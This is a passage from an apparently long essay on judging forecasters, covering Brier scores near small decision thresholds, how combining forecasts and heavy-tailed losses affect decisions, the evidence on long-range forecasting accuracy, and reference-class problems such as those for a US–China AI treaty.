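Flores and colleagues prefer to average losses only over thresholds that a decision-maker might plausibly use. Their example is tamoxifen, a drug that doctors recommend to prevent breast cancer when a patient's risk is high enough. Experts disagree about whether the cut-off should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared four models that predict this risk, and found that doctors who chose by Brier score would have rejected the best model for this decision. Three models had a Brier score of 0.0263, and the fourth, which the researchers had tuned to a 2% threshold, scored much worse at 0.0415. But over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the tuned model had the lowest average loss, 0.000545 against 0.000662 for each of the others.

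The same method gives the leader a more useful figure if she knows that her threshold is between 0.5% and 2%. The forecaster's error costs her $750 million on average over that range, compared with $16 million over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. But even with a score that counts losses only at her exact threshold of 1%, it takes about 780 questions to detect the error at two standard errors.

### Combining forecasts near zero

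Many machine forecasters combine several estimates into one, and when probabilities are near zero, the choice of method can decide whether a leader acts. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares ways of combining two probabilities. Given 30% and 80%, the results range from 55% to 86%, and four of the methods lead to the same decision at a threshold of 50%.

If the leader acts only when the probability is above 1%, two of the most common methods of combining forecasts can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose one model estimates a probability of 3% and another estimates 0.3%. Their simple average is 1.65%, so the leader would act. Many forecasting researchers instead average the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. Converted back to a probability, that average is 0.96%, which is below her threshold.

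Researchers have also improved tournament scores by "extremizing", which means multiplying the average log-odds by a number above 1. Multiplying by 1.5 moves a forecast of 60% only to about 65%, but it moves a forecast of 0.96% to about 0.1%. If the tournament has few rare events, its scores will barely show that the adjustment has made low forecasts ten times too low.

Tammet and colleagues argue that the right way to combine estimates depends on how they relate to each other. Averaging is right if each estimate describes a different possible situation, only one of which is real. Multiplying the odds is right if the estimates start from the same even odds and draw on independent evidence. Language models trained on the same web pages don't have independent evidence, so multiplying their odds counts some of the evidence twice.

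### How big will the disaster be?

The disaster in the example costs a fixed $100 billion, but real disasters vary in size. A question like "Will a pandemic kill more than a million people?" resolves to Yes whether the toll is 1.1 million or 100 million.

Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguished yes/no bets from exposures whose payoff varies with the size of the event. They called the first "binaries" and the second "vanilla", terms from options trading. They warned that people often answer the yes/no question when they need to know about the exposure, and that using binary bets to protect against a variable loss can be disastrous.

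*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) measures how much the expected loss from disasters can differ from an estimate based only on their probability. Let K be the size at which an event counts as a disaster. Multiplying K by the probability of exceeding it underestimates the expected loss from such events, because most of them exceed K by some margin. If sizes follow a bell curve, the margin is small. When K is the level that only 1% of events exceed, the true expected loss is about 1.14 times the estimate.

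The margin is much larger if sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is above 1, the true figure is then α/(α − 1) times the shortcut, however high K is. In the "80/20" pattern, where a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land, α is 1.16 and the true figure is more than 7 times the shortcut.

Suppose the leader's $100 billion is the smallest loss that counts as a disaster, and that disaster sizes follow this 80/20 pattern. The average disaster then costs about $725 billion. If the $1 billion precaution would prevent the entire loss, her threshold falls from 1% to about 0.14%. She should then take the precaution even if she believes the forecast of 0.2%, which is ten times too low. Her underestimate of the disaster's size would therefore have mattered as much as the forecaster's underestimate of its probability.

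Probability and expected loss can even move in opposite directions. In Taleb's example, a skewed (lognormal) variable keeps the same mean while its spread parameter doubles from 1 to 2. The probability of exceeding the mean falls from 31% to 16%, but the expected payoff from results above the mean rises from 0.69 to 0.84 times the mean. Risky start-ups similarly succeed less often but earn more when they do. Taleb also describes how the bank Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a property "collapse" in 2007 with a position that would gain from a mild fall in prices but lose heavily from a severe one.

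### Does skill with yes/no questions help at all?

Taleb and Tetlock later disagreed about what follows from this. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers describe their forecasting research and Taleb's work on extreme risks as complementary, and say the 2013 paper recognised this. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reply that the 2013 paper meant "the exact opposite". They argue that skill at predicting whether a loss will exceed some level gives no information about the expected loss, because the average size of losses above that level can change independently of the chance of exceeding it.

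Skill at forecasting whether an event will exceed K can still help in estimating expected loss. The expected loss from events above K is the probability of exceeding K times their average size. If a forecaster learns that a pandemic has become twice as likely, but nothing about its severity, the expected loss doubles. Her skill at forecasting the probability is a misleading guide to expected loss only when the news also changes the likely size, as in the lognormal example.

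Forecasts at several sizes would help further. Taleb and colleagues write the expected loss from events above K as

K × P(K) + ∫_K^∞ P(x) dx

where P(x) is the probability that the loss exceeds x. Every term is a yes/no probability, so in principle a leader could build up the expected loss from many yes/no forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a pandemic with more than 1 million deaths, 3% for more than 10 million and 1% for more than 100 million. With a world population of 8 billion, the expected number of deaths could be anywhere from about 1.3 million to 83 million. Nearly all of that range comes from not knowing how far above 100 million the toll might go, so the leader most needs forecasts about the rarest events, for which there is least data to test them.

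Taleb and colleagues believe that α is well below 1 for both pandemics and wars, which makes the theoretical expected loss infinite. Death tolls can't exceed the world's population, so the actual expected loss is finite, but it would depend heavily on the worst cases.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers argue that forecasting skill is valuable because it reduces the number of false alarms for each correct warning. In their illustration, superforecasters who warn often enough to catch half of all events also raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where no event occurs, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters who catch the same share. If these rates held for a kind of disaster that occurs in 20 out of 1,000 cases, both groups would catch ten disasters, but the superforecasters would raise about 157 false alarms and the ordinary forecasters about 304. That difference would save a government a lot of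 wasted effort. But the rates are rough approximations for ordinary tournament questions, and Tetlock and his co-authors expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

### Are precise probabilities worth having?

Taleb and colleagues also doubt that small refinements matter. They ask whether moving the estimate for a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers ask what a prudent president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A change in probability matters to a decision only when it crosses the threshold at which some available action becomes worth taking. Few actions have a threshold between 15% and 17%, but the threshold for stockpiling masks could easily lie between 1% and 10%.

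Vague language can hide much larger differences. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recall that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave one military plan about a 30% chance of success. But they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were favourable.

Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to test whether numerical precision improves accuracy. When they rounded the numbers to match common verbal categories, including those that US intelligence analysts are supposed to use, the forecasts consistently became less accurate, so the extra detail was not just noise.

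This is good evidence that precise numbers carry information, but the tournament asked about events whose probabilities were likely to be between 10% and 90%. The data probably still include many forecasts close to zero, because forecasters could update as deadlines approached. Most of those forecasts were for events that had once seemed possible but had little time left to happen, whereas a rare disaster is unlikely from the start.

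A rounding test based on the Brier score would also miss much of what matters for decisions when probabilities are near zero. Rounding a correct forecast of 0.2% up to 2.5% worsens the expected score by only 0.0005, but it would cause the leader in the example to spend $1 billion on a precaution that isn't worth it.

### Eliciting very low probabilities

Nobody had tested whether superforecasting methods work for extreme risks when Tetlock, Lu and Mellers wrote in 2022. They did not know how rare an event has to be before the methods stop helping. They mentioned accuracy measures statisticians have designed for rare events, and a planned series of studies with Ezra Karger, one of ForecastBench's creators, on how superforecasters and experts judge risks to human survival.

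In one forecasting tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts put it at 6%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the true figures could be higher or lower. A later project brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on the risk of extinction from AI. One side put it at 25% and the other at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. More careful thought may therefore not be enough to produce a reliable estimate.

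Forecasters can try to avoid estimating tiny probabilities by splitting a rare event into steps that are each fairly likely, given the ones before. If a disaster requires three steps with probabilities of 30%, 25% and 27%, its probability is their product, about 2%. Forecasters have a track record with probabilities in the range of each step, but their errors multiply too. A forecaster who underestimates every step by ten percentage points gets 20%, 15% and 17%, which multiply to about 0.5%, again below the leader's threshold.

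## Does accuracy over months predict accuracy over decades?

A good short-range record could mislead a leader about a long-range question in two ways. Accuracy may fall as the horizon lengthens, so that even the best forecaster knows little about 2050. The ranking of forecasters may also change, so that those who do best over months do no better than others over decades. If accuracy falls but the ranking holds, she should still prefer the forecaster with the best record but trust each forecast less. If the ranking changes, the record gives her no reason to prefer that forecaster.

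Almost all the evidence on this question concerns people. ForecastBench collects machine forecasts for dates up to ten years away, but Good Judgment pointed out in 2026 that only a fraction of its questions had resolved, and that those tended to have the shortest horizons. The human results apply to machines if longer horizons make questions harder for both in the same way. That is plausible where the events themselves are hard to predict, but machines may also have weaknesses at long range that human data would not reveal.

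### How quickly does accuracy fall?

Philip Tetlock began measuring the decline in the late 1980s, long before the Good Judgment Project, in a study called Expert Political Judgment. He asked specialists to estimate probabilities for countries inside and outside their field. A typical question was whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years.

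The experts' accuracy fell less than Tetlock suggested when he later wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out", a phrase people sometimes cite as evidence that nobody can forecast further ahead. Luke Muehlhauser found this when he looked up the scores while writing *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking foundation where he worked. The table converts those scores into two more familiar figures: the typical gap between a stated probability and the observed frequency, and the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts captured.

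| Forecasts | Typical gap | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

Even the experts' short-term forecasts captured only about a sixth of the variation, so their accuracy had little room to fall. AI Impacts notes that simple extrapolations of past trends beat all the human forecasters. "Short-term" mostly meant one or two years and "long-term" three to five, so these results can't settle how accuracy changes over decades.

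The Good Judgment Project covered shorter periods but tracked the decline more closely. AI Impacts quotes its finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from an unpublished project report that measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. A forecaster who guesses scores 0.5, and one who always ranks the two correctly scores 1. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters were close to 0.5. Superforecasters were well above it and roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

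Muehlhauser considers this compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer horizons, but it is also compatible with a steep decline that starts after the first year. Most of the project's forecasts were made only one to six months ahead, and a ten-year forecast reaches about ten times as far as the longest one on the chart.

The comparison at 300 days is still more useful to a leader than a superforecaster's overall score. The project's best forecasters spent more time updating their forecasts, which improves a score averaged over the whole life of a question. A leader who has to choose a policy this year can't wait for those updates, so for a question about 2050 she has only the first forecast.

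### Why long-range forecasts can score better

Public forecasting sites have some data on longer horizons. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists write their own questions and anyone can settle them. Forecasts with longer horizons scored better.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
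| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

If long-range forecasts score better than short-range ones, it is probably because the questions differ, not because people know more about the distant future than about next month. More of the long-range questions may be about dramatic changes that rarely happen. A forecaster who can't tell which of these changes are more likely can still score well by always giving a low probability.

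Long-range questions get better scores than short-range ones on average, even though accuracy on any one question can improve as its deadline approaches. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. The blogger niplav, whose code Rethink Priorities used, found evidence of this pattern in the same data.

The last column of the table supports this explanation. It gives the score users would have expected if their probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, which depends only on how close their forecasts were to 0% or 100%. This expected score fell almost exactly as the actual score did, so users were more confident about the long-range questions and had some reason for that confidence.

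Metaculus showed the opposite pattern. Across 798 resolved questions, the crowd's Brier score worsened from 0.151 at horizons under a year to 0.169 at the longest horizons in the data. Metaculus writes stricter questions than PredictionBook and its moderators settle them, but few of its long-range questions had resolved, and the two sites attract different subjects. Because their results conflict, neither site is a sound basis for estimating how fast accuracy declines as horizons lengthen.

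On both sites, however, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and this bias grew with the horizon. Rethink Priorities fitted a line to the forecasts of PredictionBook's more active users. On that line, a 60% forecast corresponds to a 55% chance if the deadline is less than a year away, but to only 41% if it is more than five years away. Rethink Priorities advises against using the line to correct forecasts, partly because it fitted new data poorly at long horizons. One possible cause of the bias is that people are reluctant to give a low probability to a plausible story about the next decade, even when most such stories don't come true.

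In the PredictionBook data, users who made a single forecast had an average Brier score of 0.245, barely better than always answering 50%, while those who made more than 100 averaged 0.153. Frequent users' advantage did not seem to depend on the horizon, which suggests that whatever makes someone good at forecasts for next year also helps with forecasts for three or four years ahead. But users chose their own questions, so frequent users may have picked ones that suited them.

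The forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If someone made a hundred forecasts in 2015 about the world in 2020, the pandemic would have affected many of them. The 1,369 forecasts with horizons of more than five years come from a site that had existed for about 13 years, so they cover only a few separate periods.

### Why old predictions teach so little

Researchers could avoid the wait by scoring predictions that people made decades ago. Muehlhauser tried this and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them.

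Many of the predictions are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the researchers who tried to score it found two sources, neither of which had figures for 2000.

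Even a correct prediction is hard to interpret without a probability, and most forecasters gave none. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if she was 50% confident, but badly overconfident if she was 90% confident. There is also usually no baseline, such as an extrapolated trend or a poll of educated people from the same year, to show whether the prediction was difficult. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them.

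Even if one method proved more accurate, it would rarely be possible to tell why from the old studies, because forecasters were not randomly assigned to methods. It is also unclear how far the results apply to people who work differently. Muehlhauser's colleagues, for example, knew about base rates and had practised calibration, but they wrote their questions in a hurry, often about events with no base rate.

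Published success rates vary widely. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and colleagues in which 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% beyond that. It also cites an exercise in which 13 of 18 long-range predictions (72%) came true. It is difficult to judge the forecasters' skill from these rates without knowing how hard the predictions were.

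The 14% may also be too harsh. Muehlhauser commissioned the researchers behind that study to score more than 400 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, using a method modelled on their earlier one. They treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but they marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Another forecaster predicted in 1978 that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990. The real figure was 58.5%, but they also counted this as a failure because the share had first reached 55% in 1985.

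### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

The best long-range test so far comes from a side project of Expert Political Judgment. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked some forecasters to make predictions 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score them all. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

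To give the forecasters a fair chance, the researchers chose outcomes that change slowly and avoided questions nobody could answer, such as who would be president in 25 years. One set of questions asked whether each of 21 candidates, from North Korea to Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test. The other set had 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border between two countries would move. Within 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved to Yes.

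Thirteen people, including four nuclear specialists, answered the nuclear questions in 1988. In 1997, 34 people answered both sets of questions, including 11 nuclear specialists and 9 specialists in borders and secession. The non-specialists were highly educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute per country and could choose only multiples of 10%, so 65% of answers were zero.

The table gives their Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show the scores of a rule that always answers with the true frequency of change over that period. Nobody could have known that frequency in 1988 or 1997.

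| Horizon | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error over 25 years was about half that of the base-rate rule. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists were no more accurate than the generalists. Both groups still beat the base-rate rule, but their advantage shrank over time, and by 25 years their error was about an eighth lower than the rule's.

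*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up commentary by the same researchers, reports how AUC changed between 5-year and 25-year forecasts. The nuclear experts' AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The rate of decline therefore depends on the subject, and it differed greatly between these two even though the researchers chose both because they change slowly.

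The commentary adopts an explanation from Treisman, one of three specialists who responded to the study. He argues that expertise helps when an outcome has regular causes that outsiders tend to miss. To build a bomb, a country needs certain technology, and its leaders must want one enough to risk sanctions. Borders move for many reasons, which vary from place to place. An AI treaty seems closer to the border questions, since many sequences of events could lead to one.

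The number of answers makes the evidence of skill look stronger than it is. Only three countries on the list changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan tested its weapons just after India did, so the three cases are not fully independent. The experts' advantage has a p-value below 0.001, but the calculation treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as independent observations, even though a different course of events in South Asia would have changed many of them at once.

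Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this kind of fragility. The nuclear experts also gave Iran an average 52% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, and it had not done so by 2022. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if it had, the experts' advantage grew slightly. When they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired nuclear weapons as well, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. They also concede that they posed "easy questions in a placid period of history".

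The more important result for the leader is that the nuclear experts were ahead at 10 years and still ahead at 25. This suggests that a ranking can hold over a longer horizon, though part of the continuity comes from the use of cumulative questions. Pakistan's 1998 tests settled the 1997 group's 5-, 10- and 25-year questions at once, so anyone who was right about Pakistan over five years was nearly certain to be right over 25. Even five years is much longer than the forecasts behind machine forecasters' track records.

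Cumulative questions also require a skill that short-range questions don't test. If the chance of an event in each period is f and the periods are independent, its chance over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10% chance in five years becomes 41% over 25 years if the risk stays constant. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave long-range answers below what this calculation implies, probably because they stayed too close to their first estimate. The nuclear experts came closest to it. So a forecaster with perfect five-year probabilities could still give poor 25-year ones. But the calculation is a fair standard only if the risk is constant, and for a fast-changing technology it may not be.

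The researchers also projected the decline further by fitting a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years:

Brier score after t years = 1/(1 + (t/α)^(−β))

Here α and β are positive parameters that set how soon and how steeply the error rises. On the fitted curve, just after 50 years border forecasts become no better than always answering 50%, while the nuclear experts' forecasts are still much better than that after a century. Three horizons are not many for fitting a curve with two parameters. Always answering 50% is also easy to beat when most of the events never happen.

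On another question, about nuclear war, two groups gave nearly the same long-range forecasts, so knowing which had the better short-range record doesn't help anyone choose between them. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, compared with 13% for the others. None was used, so the experts scored better. But over 50 years the experts gave 29% and the others 30%, and over 100 years they gave 40% and 42%.

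The record also depended on there being no nuclear attack before 2007. If there had been one, the experts' average Brier score on these forecasts would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others.

### Do better short-range forecasters agree about 2100?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to find out whether short-range accuracy can help people decide whom to believe about the distant future. The figures of 1% and 6% for human extinction by 2100 come from this tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

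Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups and could revise their answers. In later stages, the organisers encouraged them to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and that the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030.

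The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median superforecaster put it at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *The Returns to Science*, which weighs the benefits of research against the dangers of new technology, treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophes.

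By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The largest gap between any two groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

This near-equality hides errors in opposite directions. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

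The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

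This effort brought some benefit, as a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them around the third percentile. But individual participants, whether superforecasters or experts, failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

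The institute says the rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The rules would be less useful to a leader than their scores suggest, because she would get no warning of change from a rule that always predicts no change.

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants in the most accurate quarter did not consistently expect more or less danger than those in the least accurate quarter.

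### What a correlation near zero means

The most accurate people in both groups did not lean the same way, so a leader can't use their forecasting records to choose between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6% for extinction.

The result doesn't show that short-range accuracy is useless at long range. Nobody knows what will happen by 2100, so the institute could only compare forecasters' short-range accuracy with their long-range estimates, not with the accuracy of those estimates. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 4%. Half the skilled forecasters answer 3% and half answer 5%, while half the unskilled ones answer 0.5% and half answer 7.5%. Both groups average 4%, so the correlation between skill and estimate is zero. Yet the skilled forecasters are off by one percentage point and the unskilled ones by 3.5, so in this example short-range accuracy is an excellent guide to long-range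 accuracy despite the zero correlation.

A strong correlation would also have been hard to interpret. Little changed on many of the 38 questions, so people who expect things to stay much as they are would have done well on them. Such people would also tend to give low estimates of risk for 2100. Their accuracy and their low estimates would then have the same cause, so the accuracy wouldn't be evidence that the estimates are right.

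Luck also weakens any correlation. The relevant formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the differences in measured accuracy that reflects lasting differences in skill. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* finds that even 100 questions are not enough to reveal such differences dependably, and this tournament had 38. Some of those also moved together. Somebody who expected fast progress in AI would have gained on four questions at once, which is closer to one piece of luck or insight than to four.

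The participants were also unusually good forecasters to begin with. When a sample contains only a narrow range of skill, skill can't explain much of the variation in anything else. If the correlation in the wider population is r, and the spread of skill in the sample is a fraction u of the spread in that population, the correlation in the sample is about

ur/√(1 − r² + u²r²)

Suppose the correlation among educated people in general is 0.5, and skill varies a third as much among the participants. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.19 among the participants. If a quarter of the differences in measured accuracy reflect skill, the observed correlation falls to about 0.09. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the institute could not have distinguished this one from zero. The one-third and the one-quarter are guesses, since nobody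 has measured either, but they are not extreme, and they are enough to hide a relationship that most researchers would call substantial.

Evidence also suggests that the short-range questions did not capture the main disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. People who agree about 2024 will get the same scores for 2024, however much they disagree about 2100. Four months of discussion did not bring the experts and superforecasters much closer together. The researchers suggest that people seek evidence for their existing views more freely when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them.

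*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends a popular way to improve AI forecasts, which is to hold frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away to find out which kinds of forecasters deserve more weight on longer-range questions. It acknowledges that extending such track records to long horizons remains an open problem. The plan can work only if rival views of the long-range future imply different answers to the short-range questions. They might for questions about next year's AI benchmarks, but almost certainly wouldn't for questions about next year's elections.

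The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, which will allow a comparison between accuracy over about two years and accuracy over about eight. On one of these questions, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts' squared error will be larger by 0.008 if he doesn't, and the superforecasters' will be larger by 0.15 if he does.

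## Why are events without precedent harder to forecast?

Novelty and distance in time often go together, but they cause separate problems. Demographers can estimate quite well how many 60-year-olds France will have in 2060, because those people are already alive and death rates change slowly. In the summer of 2026, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. They were forecasting only about six months ahead, but no machine had ever solved a problem of that standing.

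An unprecedented question is about an event with no agreed set of similar past cases. It is hard to answer because forecasters normally start from such a set.

### The reference class problem

A forecaster usually starts with the base rate from a reference class and adjusts it for whatever is unusual about the present case. For example, if 40 of the last 100 similar coalition governments lasted their full term, she might start at 40% for a new one and go up to 50% because it has a large majority. Even if she misjudges how much the majority matters, she is unlikely to be far off.

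But every event belongs to many classes, and the choice of class can change the forecast. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that versions of this problem arise for all the main interpretations of probability, not just for frequentism, which defines probability as a frequency within a class and is usually thought to be the only one affected. They arise even for subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, a forecaster can't escape the problem by saying that 1% is just her opinion. She still needs a reason to treat the event as more like one set of cases than another.

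The problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions at once, according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. A bank with 100,000 borrowers can compare its predictions with actual repayments by age, by income and by region, and correct them where they are wrong. But the paper also states that statistical tools can't solve the problem for an individual case, and a leader who asks about an AI treaty has only one case.

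### Reference classes for an AI treaty

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the United States and China will sign a treaty within ten years to slow AI development and allow inspection of data centres. One possible reference class is arms control between rivals. Washington and Moscow signed agreements to limit nuclear arms in five of the seven decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, which gives a base rate of 71% per decade.

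She might object that the AI treaty needs inspectors, whereas in the 1970s the two sides relied mainly on satellites to check each other's missiles. In 1987, 1991 and 2010 they signed treaties that let inspectors visit missile bases, so the rate for agreements with intrusive inspection is three decades in seven, or 43%.

A third class is moratoria on a technology. The nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in 1958, biologists paused some genetic-engineering experiments in 1974, and governments agreed in 1972 to give up biological weapons and in 1987 to cut the use of ozone-destroying chemicals. But the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 and secretly kept developing biological weapons, so a strict forecaster would count only two successes. Failures are even harder to define. The success rate would be 40% if a forecaster counted four successes in ten serious attempts, but 2% if they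 counted two successes among a hundred dangerous technologies.

| Reference class | Rough count | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and Moscow limit nuclear arms | 5 of 7 decades | 71% |
| Washington and Moscow allow inspection of missile bases | 3 of 7 decades | 43% |
| Moratoria on a technology | 2 to 4 successes, in 10 to 100 cases | 2–40% |
| Washington and Beijing sign their own arms treaty | 0 of 7 decades | 0% |

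The last row limits the class to the right two countries. A common correction for small samples adds one success and one failure, which turns 0 out of 7 into 1 out of 9, or 11%. That class also leaves out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which she might want to include because both countries joined it and it lets inspectors into commercial chemical plants. It is excluded because it has almost 200 members.

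The forecaster cannot determine which row to use by counting past cases. The machine forecasters that Astral Codex Ten consulted gave a similar treaty 1% and 2.2%, well below most of these rates, so they either chose a reference class with a much lower rate or adjusted a long way down. On an ordinary tournament question, the rate for the obvious class needs only a small adjustment. Here, the forecast depends almost entirely on judging which class to use and how far to adjust, and a good tournament score is only weak evidence of skill at those judgments.

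### When the questions change

Machine-learning engineers call a related problem distribution shift. It occurs when the kinds of cases a system handles, or their frequencies, differ from those in its training data. For example, a system that reads X-rays accurately and with well-calibrated confidence at the hospital where it was trained may be less accurate and less well calibrated at another hospital with different scanners and patients.

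Sometimes new questions differ from a forecaster's record only in the mix of cases. Suppose a forecaster's Brier score is 0.05 on elections and 0.20 on wars. A leader whose questions are 80% about wars and 20% about elections can expect a score of 0.17, provided that these wars and elections are like the ones in the record. She can't calculate an expected score this way for a kind of question that has never resolved, because the forecaster has no score on such questions.

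A worse problem arises if the same evidence starts to mean something different. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to every claim that something dramatic will happen within a year, and 5% of such claims come true. Her calibration is perfect and her score is 0.0475. Then change speeds up, and 30% of the claims come true. If she goes on saying 5%, her score rises to

0.3 × 0.95² + 0.7 × 0.05² = 0.2725

Someone who knew the new frequency would score 0.21, and someone who knew nothing and always answered 50% would score 0.25. The forecaster now does worse than both, though she hasn't changed her method. Nobody could have predicted this from her old record, and nobody can correct her forecasts until some outcomes from the new period are known.

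### Economists and recessions

Forecasters can miss a break in a pattern even when there are plenty of precedents. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as any year in which a country's output fell, and found 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years (12%). The table shows what the average private-sector forecast predicted in April of the year before.

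| | Forecast: output grows | Forecast: output falls |
|---|---|---|
| Output grew | 1,145 | 8 |
| Output fell | 148 | 5 |

Economists' forecasts were right about the direction of growth 88% of the time, but a rule that always predicts growth would have been right slightly more often, in 1,153 cases against 1,150. Economists foresaw only 5 of the 153 recessions, and none of the 70 that came before the global financial crisis. By October of the recession year, they had recognised 118 of the 153. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were about as accurate. According to a column on VoxEU, an economics site, the failure to foresee recessions also appears in earlier periods and with a more precise definition of recession.

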